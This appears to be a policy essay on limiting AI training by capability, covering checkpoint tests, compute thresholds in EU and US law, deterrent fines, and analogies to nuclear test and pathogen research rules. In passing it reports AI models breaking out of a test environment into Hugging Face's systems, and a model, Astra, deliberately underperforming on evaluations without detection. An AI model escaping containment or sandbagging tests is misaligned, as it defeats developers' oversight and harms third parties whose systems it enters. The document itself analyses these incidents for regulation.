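OpenAI gave both the Astra results and an incident in July as reasons for slowing down, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the hold on its largest run. In the July incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, a pause that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) ties to that incident. The pause of 7 August is the clearest effect of the tests alone.

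Two later decisions are easy to confuse with it. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October. The other decision was about release. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

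The Astra tests constrained development by changing the conditions under which work could continue, which would be impossible if the strict collapse argument were right. They did not cap the model's capabilities, and OpenAI's framework did not require a cap, because it allows development of even a Critical model to continue once the safeguards are good enough. A law could use the same test to forbid further training outright.

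OpenAI was late in specifying its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) found that the company was still rewriting the document in August, when models were already approaching or reaching the thresholds.

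How long the tests take also matters when drafting a law. OpenAI needed a few days to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability, and another 25 to conclude that Astra had it. That is almost as long as the 29-day run in the example above. The testing took this long partly because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Experts also had the model try to break into a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found ways into both.

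A law that stopped training only on proof that a model was over the limit would have had to wait for all of this. If it instead stopped training whenever the developer could not rule that out, it would have applied within days but caused more false alarms. OpenAI has since moved towards putting the burden of proof on the developer. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration and was still working out the framework.

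### Abilities that arrive after the test

A checkpoint can pass every test and still become a model that breaks the limit, most obviously through post-training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or prompting it to reason in steps. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have covered a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one.

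Those figures predate reasoning models such as o1, whose large gains for little extra compute suggest that the problem has grown. Compute alone is therefore a poor guide to when to test. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that reasoning methods can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Its framework from that year ties routine tests to planned deployments and leaves the company to choose which checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

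The shift towards post-training helps testers in one way, because a model partway through reinforcement learning already follows instructions and uses tools. Its checkpoints therefore resemble the finished product far more closely than pre-training checkpoints do. The runs that OpenAI held back in August were of this kind. But this helps only if the developer tests during the run, and Google DeepMind commits to checking for a material change in capability only when a post-training run is complete.

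Better tools can also make a model more capable after training has ended, as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with simple and better set-ups showed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Stopping a training run partway can't prevent gains from software written a year later, so a limit on training would also need a rule about retesting finished models. Models may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to.

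Someone who favours limits on training can grant all this and reply that the tests do not have to catch every small breach, because large jumps are the most dangerous and the easiest to see. If each round of tests has only a 60% chance of flagging a model that is well over the limit, and the errors are independent, three rounds will all miss it about 6% of the time. In practice the errors will often have a common cause, such as a weak scaffold reused in every round, so it would be better to have a different team run some of the rounds. The Astra case supports the reply up to a point. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and a few days of preliminary tests were enough to show that Astra might be in a different class.

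Margins can cover much of the rest, but they have to be large. With tests at every doubling and a five-day wait, the run in the example overshot by a factor of 2.7. If post-training then adds the equivalent of another fivefold increase in compute, the developer needs a margin of about 13.5 times, equivalent to one and a half to four years of improvement in training efficiency. Few developers would accept that. They could shrink the margin by post-training each checkpoint properly before testing it, so that the test captures most of the later gain. This would have added little compute when fine-tuning took about 1% of a run's total. It would add more now that developers do more reinforcement learning, but that is probably still a smaller sacrifice than a year of progress.

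## How does a compute threshold serve as a presumption that triggers capability tests?

Forecasting a model's abilities and testing its checkpoints both take skilled people, time and chips, so a regulator cannot demand them for every training run. A hybrid rule uses compute to choose which runs need testing. If a planned run exceeds a set amount of compute, the developer has to tell the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine what else the developer must do.

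One reply to Premise 1 of the collapse argument is the compute presumption, under which crossing a compute threshold creates a presumption that triggers capability tests. The EU has already made this presumption law.

### The initial filter

Heim and Koessler made the main case for this arrangement in 2024. No available measure is both easy to take and closely tied to danger, so they argue that more burdensome duties should depend on better measures. Compute is easy to count but a crude guide to risk, so they would use it as an "initial filter" that triggers inexpensive, preliminary duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests. A test of dangerous capabilities is a better guide to risk and can justify expensive safeguards.

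Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a platform does.

Capability evaluations would make a bad first filter, partly because they come late. Developers can also manipulate test scores much more easily than compute. They can choose convenient tests or build a model that does badly on the benchmark but keeps the underlying skill, whereas cutting compute for a given training method makes the model weaker. Checking a capability claim requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it, which regulators may lack. Thorough evaluations are expensive, and a regulator that used them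 as a first filter would have to run them on every model.

Heim and Koessler think compute should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs, but they make an exception for a few precautions. Protecting the weights against theft is the clearest case, because they may be stolen while the developer waits for test results. If the tests then show little risk, the developer should be free to drop the precaution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds thresholds for estimated risk to those for compute and capabilities, and argues that none of the three can replace the others.

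### The EU's presumption, step by step

The AI Act follows this design fairly closely. *Article 51* classifies general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities as models "with systemic risk". Capability is the legal test, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP counts as evidence of it. Because the law defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the European Commission's guidelines treat the standard as one that changes as those models improve.

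Under *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after it meets the threshold or learns that it will. Suppose the company in the 29-day example finishes its estimate on the evening before the run starts. The Act requires notice "without delay", but the two-week limit falls on day 14, when the run will have used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly half its total and almost five times the threshold. Article 52 does not require the developer to delay the start or wait for an answer.

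A developer that contests the presumption in its notification bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer may cite forecast test scores but not planned safeguards, because safeguards don't make the model itself less capable. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

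This resembles Heim and Koessler's proposal that developers drop precautions after testing shows that a model is harmless, but the timing is awkward. Under Article 52, a developer can submit its arguments with the notification, which should usually come before training, when the developer has only forecasts. The procedure therefore works better for a developer that can predict its model will be weak than for one that discovers this only after training.

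The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a model with systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, data, abilities and number of users. A developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer should have notified the Commission about a model and didn't, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the developer.

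*Article 55* sets out what follows from being in the class. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

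The threshold did not change in 2026. The EU amended the Act in May, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline since updated by its research service, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets it at 10^25. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler had counted one officially reported model above it in the EU, with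 perhaps a handful of others.

### American thresholds

The 2023 US executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training above these thresholds, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of any adversarial tests. The order did not require them to protect the weights or run the tests. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to lead companies to do both anyway, since few would want to report that they had done nothing.

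California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 operations, and both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws make the figure part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is excluded and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is included, whatever their capabilities. Under the EU's rule, developers can rebut the presumption for models above the threshold, and regulators can designate models below it. That makes the European rule more accurate in principle, but it requires regulators to assess the arguments.

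### Notice or restraint?

The EU's presumption mostly gives the Commission notice of training without restricting it. It does impose some duties during the run, because the Commission expects developers to assess and mitigate risk continuously from the start of pre-training. A developer would arguably be in breach if it found a grave danger at a checkpoint, could not reduce it and kept training.

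Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not name any capability at which training must stop. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to its own list in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, issue fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's list does not include ordering a developer to halt a training run, though a demand to reduce risk might come close. Whether the Act covers models that a developer never sells is also uncertain, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research before they reach the market.

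Notice still has some value, because a regulator that knows in March that a large run will end in May can have evaluators ready. With little drafting, the legislature could also turn the notice into a restraint by adding that a run above the threshold may not continue past a set checkpoint until tests show that the model is below a stated level of capability. Compute would then determine when testing begins, but the limit on training would be based on capability. This limit would have the weaknesses of checkpoint tests, including the overshoot while the developer waits for results.

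### Permission before training

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a stricter system for the largest AI projects, modelled on how American regulators approve drugs and aircraft. Developers would need approval at two main points, before large-scale training and again before deployment.

At the second gate the regulator can look at experiments on a finished model. At the first it can only judge a plan. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives a good idea of what an application might contain. Its list for developers includes:

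- the expected start and end dates and the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
- where the computing cluster is and who owns it.

A regulator with this file could refuse an application if the security was weak, the data included sequences from dangerous viruses, the developer had no credible plan for testing checkpoints, or the forecast capability was too high or too uncertain.

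This last ground directly addresses Premise 1. In a permission system training is illegal by default, so the regulator can prevent a dangerous capability without first observing it. It only has to find that the developer hasn't shown the capability will be absent. But forecasts of particular abilities are poor. If the regulator insists on strong evidence, almost no frontier run will qualify, and the compute threshold becomes in effect a compute cap. If it accepts weak evidence, the first gate is mostly a check on security and planning.

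It could avoid some of this by granting permission in instalments. The developer might receive approval for the first quarter of a run, submit test results from the checkpoint, and then apply for the next quarter. In the 29-day example, leaving the chips idle for three five-day waits would raise the cost of the run by about half, though a developer with other work for its chips would lose less.

### Is compute still a good filter?

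The hybrid depends on compute roughly identifying the models that should be tested. Hooker (2024) doubted that it would in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. A regulator can tolerate a crude measure if it uses the threshold only to decide whom to examine.

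This is a good reply to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because their developers only do some unnecessary testing and, in the EU, can rebut the presumption. It is a much weaker reply to the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, because those models may not be tested at all.

Efficiency gains make such misses more likely. The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If training efficiency has since improved at the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate, capabilities that required 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would require between about 5 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. The lower figure is below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

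Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on the law's purpose. A law against a fixed ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, needs a threshold that falls as models can gain that ability with less compute. The EU's test is relative to the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A threshold that had risen at that rate since the end of 2023 would now be about 6 × 10^26. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and the gap between the two that would be needed widens every year.

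Reasoning training makes compute a weaker guide to capability, even among models built at the same time. Months before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to bring incremental gains and thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used so little, whereas the Act counts both.

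The argument still holds in a narrower form. If every developer adopts the new methods, the models trained with the most compute will probably still be the most capable, so testing models above a high compute threshold will find a new dangerous ability where it first appears. It may miss a smaller developer that reaches the same ability a year later with a tenth of the compute, but by then the regulator will at least know what to look for.

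Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else used. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the new model's total. The version of New York's RAISE bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

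Modifying an existing model opens another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company could use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for further training, more than the EU's threshold, without taking on those duties.

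### A model below the threshold

An invented case shows how these gaps combine. A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, another name for weights, on 10 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The Commission's guidelines offer a formula for the compute, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then runs a long course of reinforcement learning, which takes 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A larger model generated one trillion of the training tokens, using 200 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating those tokens took about 4 × 10^23 operations.

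| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the private training examples | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training the larger model that wrote them | 10^26 | No |

The total that counts is 8.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25 even if the developer made its estimate in good faith.

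Suppose the post-training is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found in 2023. The model then performs like one pre-trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It may well be dangerous, but no presumption applies. The Act allows the Commission to add capability benchmarks to the test, and under Recital 111 benchmarks should supplement the threshold. But the Commission reads the law to mean that only compute-based criteria oblige a developer to notify until it adopts such benchmarks. The Commission would have to identify the model on its own and designate it, most likely after release, when outsiders had published its scores. For this model, the collapse argument is right about the EU's current rule.

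Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer, lowering a threshold about tenfold to allow for better post-training. A threshold of 10^24 would cover this model even if the regulator counted only pre-training. It would also cover a great many harmless models, since a run of that size cost only about $700,000 in computing at their 2024 prices.

Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes triggers such as a developer's total spending on AI research and development. A regulator can know that figure before a training run begins, and it changes little however the developer divides compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and distillation. If the developer in the example were one of the largest AI companies, its duties would cover the model regardless of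 its FLOP count, and could include tests at checkpoints.

A spending trigger would also miss a start-up that distilled someone else's model. California and New York are especially likely to miss such developers because their heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Applying those duties to developers that exceed either threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would still miss the start-up. To reach the start-up before release, a regulator would need either a much lower compute threshold or a duty on every developer to report alarming test results, whatever the size of the model.

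## Can penalties after the fact restrain training?

A start-up that stays below every compute and revenue threshold could train a prohibited model before any regulator heard of it. The prospect of a heavy fine might still influence its decision whether to train the model, even if the regulator found out much later. If so, Premise 1 of the collapse argument is wrong, because the limit would constrain the start-up before anyone had observed the limit's trigger.

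Tax law already relies on penalties after the fact. An auditor may discover a false return years after a company filed it, but the prospect of an audit gives the company a reason to file an honest one.

### How large the fine must be

Economists have a standard model of such threats, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and Gary Becker in 1968. A person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the expected fine, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A developer faces two uncertainties, because it doesn't know whether its model will exceed the limit or whether the regulator will notice. It trains if:

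G > q × d × F

G is the developer's expected gain from the run, q is the chance that the model breaches the limit, d is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, and F is the fine. The formula assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome and can pay the fine in full.

Suppose a training run would bring in $2 billion and has a 30% chance of breaching the capability limit, and a breach has a 50% chance of being detected. The fine must then exceed $2 billion ÷ (0.3 × 0.5), or about $13.3 billion, to deter the run.

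Current fines are tiny by comparison. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An amendment cut New York's maximums to a tenth of the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

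| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $150,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $450,000 |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $55 million |
| Fine needed to deter the run | $13.3 billion | $2 billion |

None of these laws sets a capability limit. They punish failures such as not reporting a serious incident, so the comparison covers only the size of the fines. A prosecutor might be able to multiply those fines. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a LessWrong post, points out that "per violation" has no precise definition, so each missed requirement or each model might count separately. Even so, a prosecutor would need more than 13,000 violations at $1 million each to reach the necessary figure.

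### Making caution worthwhile

A fine doesn't have to stop the run to be useful. It can also make the developer plan a less capable model. With the forecasting error assumed earlier, aiming about three points lower on a capability index would cut the chance of breach from 30% to 5%, at a cost of nearly three months of progress. If that delay costs the company $500 million, caution pays when:

(0.30 − 0.05) × 0.5 × F > $500 million

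The fine now has to exceed only $4 billion. This is still far above any fine in American AI law, but it is less than a third of the fine needed to deter the run altogether.

The calculation works only if the developer has some idea which plans are risky. If capabilities were completely unpredictable, aiming lower would not reduce the chance of a breach, and the fine would work as a tax on all large training runs. So the attack on Premise 1 succeeds only if Premise 2 is also partly false, because the developer has to know something about its model's capabilities in advance. But a fine requires much less advance knowledge than a permission system does, because the developer can act on private evidence that would never convince an official.

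Errors in testing weaken the incentive. Polinsky and Shavell explain that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both reduce deterrence, because both narrow the difference in expected punishment between obeying the law and breaking it. Suppose the regulator's tests pass 20% of illegal models and fail 10% of legal ones. The benefit of caution then falls by 30%, and the fine needed to encourage it rises from $4 billion to $5.7 billion.

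The fine should also grow with the size of the breach. Under a flat fine, a developer that finds at a checkpoint that its model is already over the limit has little reason to stop training. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for punishing worse offences more heavily, so that an offender still has a reason not to commit a worse one. For a training run, the law could raise the fine with each further increase in capability, or impose a separate fine for each day of training after the developer learned of the breach.

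### When the threat is too weak

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known analysis of when to rely on penalties and when to rely on rules set in advance. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

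The first of these favors penalties, since a developer usually knows more about its own training run than a regulator does. Inability to pay is a more serious problem for them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that a company facing only lawsuits will take precautions as if the possible harm were:

chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

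A developer with $100 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would treat a possible $1 trillion disaster as if it were a $50 billion one.

A capability limit reduces this problem because the company owes the fine for making the model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that benefits someone by 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the penalty deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, but if they pay for the act itself, they need only 50.

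Even this advantage may not be enough for the start-up. If it has $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so with the chances in the example its expected fine can't exceed $150 million, even if the law sets the fine at $13.3 billion. Polinsky and Shavell recommend prison only once fines have exhausted an offender's wealth, so a legislature worried about small developers might threaten their executives with prison.

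The threat of a fine also fails if nobody notices the breach. Someone would probably notice if the model were released, but an unreleased model may stay hidden. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine needed to deter the original run rises to $67 billion. The developer is often the only party able to discover the breach, and a large fine gives it a reason not to look.

A legislature could deal with this by requiring tests, punishing developers that fail to run them, and reducing the fine for those that report a breach. In the first example, a developer that knows its model is illegal faces an expected fine of $6.7 billion, half of $13.3 billion. It would be better off confessing if it could then settle for $6.5 billion. The discount would barely weaken the deterrent to illegal training, and the regulator would learn about the breach.

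Shavell's list does not include irreversible harm. The economic model measures harm in money, so in that model a disaster is a problem for deterrence mainly because it costs more than the company owns. But deterrence never prevents every breach. The cautious developer above still has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, and fining it afterwards would not undo an epidemic that its model had helped someone start. In his 2003 analysis, Shavell favors preventing the act where penalties are too weak, as when a city fences off a reservoir instead of trying to catch polluters.

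A legislature can combine rules set in advance with penalties after the fact. In Shavell's 1983 model, using both is usually best, and the advance rule can be looser than it would be under regulation alone because the threat of liability makes riskier companies do more than the rule requires. If that threat is very weak, though, the advance rule has to be as strict as it would be alone. For AI, this suggests that a large company with valuable assets and widely tested products might need fairly light control before training, while a poorer or more secretive developer would need more.

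### The limit on nuclear tests

International law offers a precedent for limiting an act whose result nobody can measure until afterwards. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) banned American and Soviet underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Designers could predict a device's yield, but they could confirm it only by setting off the device.

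The two governments knew that predictions would sometimes be wrong. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that physicists expect to yield 145 kilotons but that yields more. According to a history from FAS, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side raised the problem in 1974, and the parties agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would check that each breach was not part of a general attempt to get around the treaty.

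The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, though both countries announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. Under verification rules agreed in 1990, a test planned above 35 kilotons was subject to on-site inspection, and one planned above 50 kilotons to a more direct measurement of the explosion. These thresholds, set well below the actual limit, resemble a compute threshold that triggers capability tests.

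So governments have accepted a limit on an activity even though they could confirm compliance only afterwards. This shows that Premise 1 is too strong. It is much weaker evidence about fines, because the treaty had none. A country that cheated risked a diplomatic dispute, or the other side's withdrawal on six months' notice.

Compliance was also hard to prove. Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic signals, which vary with the local rock, so the parties agreed to exchange geological data and calibration test results. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of violations. Arguments about whether an AI model had crossed a limit would probably be worse, since yield is a single physical quantity, while a capability score depends on the choice of test and how hard the testers try.

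The allowance for mistakes would be especially hard to copy. A bomb that yields 160 kilotons instead of 145 destroys itself in the test. Its designers keep what they learned, which has military value, but they have to build another bomb to use it. A developer whose training run overshoots the limit still has the working model, so forgiving the breach would let it keep what the limit was meant to prevent. An AI law could waive the fine for an honest mistake, but it would have to deal with the weights separately.

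### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

US policy on pathogen research has gone further than the treaty in regulating experiments by their expected results. A 2017 federal framework required extra review of research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use especially dangerous pathogens, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but they can disregard highly unlikely outcomes. Under the policy, researchers could not begin covered experiments until the funding agency had approved a plan for reducing the risks. If a covered result looked likely partway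 through an experiment, the researcher had to stop and notify the agency.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a replacement within 120 days and for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The replacement was released on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

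The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still regulates research by its expected results, but with harsher consequences. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs an independent review first. The policy reuses the old definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word to define having "the potential" for an outcome, and the original phrase remains in the underlying statute, *Title 42, §6627*.

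An AI law could use almost the same wording as this. A ban on training that seeks a prohibited capability would cover a developer that sets out to build one. A ban on training with a substantial risk of achieving that capability would cover a reckless plan. The word "achieves" would cover a model that unexpectedly exceeded the limit, which is the only one of the three cases that has to wait for a test result.

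The rule for unexpected results is also worth copying. A researcher whose work may have become dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report the problem, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Because the penalty is for missing or hiding the result, the researcher has good reason to report it quickly.

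But experts can often judge a proposed experiment from the pathogen and the planned change. A developer planning a large training run intends to improve the model at almost everything and can't predict exactly which skills will appear. Experts would probably see a non-trivial likelihood of better hacking ability in nearly every frontier run. The 2024 standard would therefore require review of almost all of them, while applying the "substantial risk" standard would depend on forecasts of specific abilities, which are still poor.

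The American government also has leverage over biologists because it funds much of their work. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded research would require a new statute. The government mostly lacks this leverage over AI companies, which train their models largely with private money. A legislature could exclude offenders from government contracts, but that would affect some developers far more than others, and would hardly matter to a start-up with no government customers.

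## Should governments be able to stop training, or only release?

Forecasts, checkpoint tests, compute thresholds and fines can all make a capability-based limit affect training, though none does so precisely. People disagree about whether governments should use them this way. Some accept that officials could stop a dangerous training run but still think they should wait until the developer wants to release the model. Members of the US Congress were also divided in 2026, when rival bills and drafts differed on which acts the government would be able to stop.

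### The case for waiting until release

Tests of a finished model are more accurate than tests of a checkpoint, and the difference matters a great deal if most projects are harmless. Suppose 5 of every 100 large training runs would produce a model over the limit. A test halfway through the run that catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others would stop 3.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of the stopped projects would be harmless. A test of the finished model that catches 90% and wrongly flags 3% would stop 4.5 dangerous projects and about 3 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but whenever dangerous runs are rare, even a fairly good early test will mostly stop harmless projects.

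Those who favour waiting also argue that training by itself harms nobody. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this case against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He argued that a trained model is a file of numbers that can do nothing until someone builds it into a system and runs it, so the law should regulate that step. This is true of the file, but developers constantly run their models while training them. Models can also cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

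Officials may also know too little to judge a model that nobody has built. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as a reason for his company's earlier caution about regulation. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. In Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he writes, a fixed list of requirements could easily direct 95% of the compliance work to things that mattered little and omit some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but a legislature usually needs longer to change a law.

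Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is as much a reason to act early as to wait.

Some critics also suspect that big companies want early controls because they can afford them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Howard warned in 2023 that licensing AI models would concentrate power in a few firms. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026.

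The charge is stronger against a licence to train than against a release test, since a licence can stop a newcomer from building anything. But recent proposals mostly exempt newcomers. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a subtler version of the worry, that companies that help the government design its tests also help decide what counts as dangerous, however neutral the statute. This could happen just as easily with a release test.

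### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 imposed fairly light requirements on developers before training. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting, a developer had to protect the model against unauthorised access, make sure it could fully shut the model down, and write a safety plan that included testing. Nobody had to approve the plan, and the bill did not limit the model's abilities. Its main prohibition was on releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

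Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting or making critical decisions.

The objection about size supports capability-based limits. The objection about setting supports regulating use, and it would count against almost any rule on training, because nobody knows during training where customers will use the model. This second objection is persuasive for a model that might screen job applicants or summarise medical notes, but much less so for one that can break into well-defended networks, since that ability is dangerous in almost any setting.

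Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047. In his June essay, he describes having mixed feelings about the bill because of a worry that rules written early would miss the real risks.

### China's exemption for unreleased models

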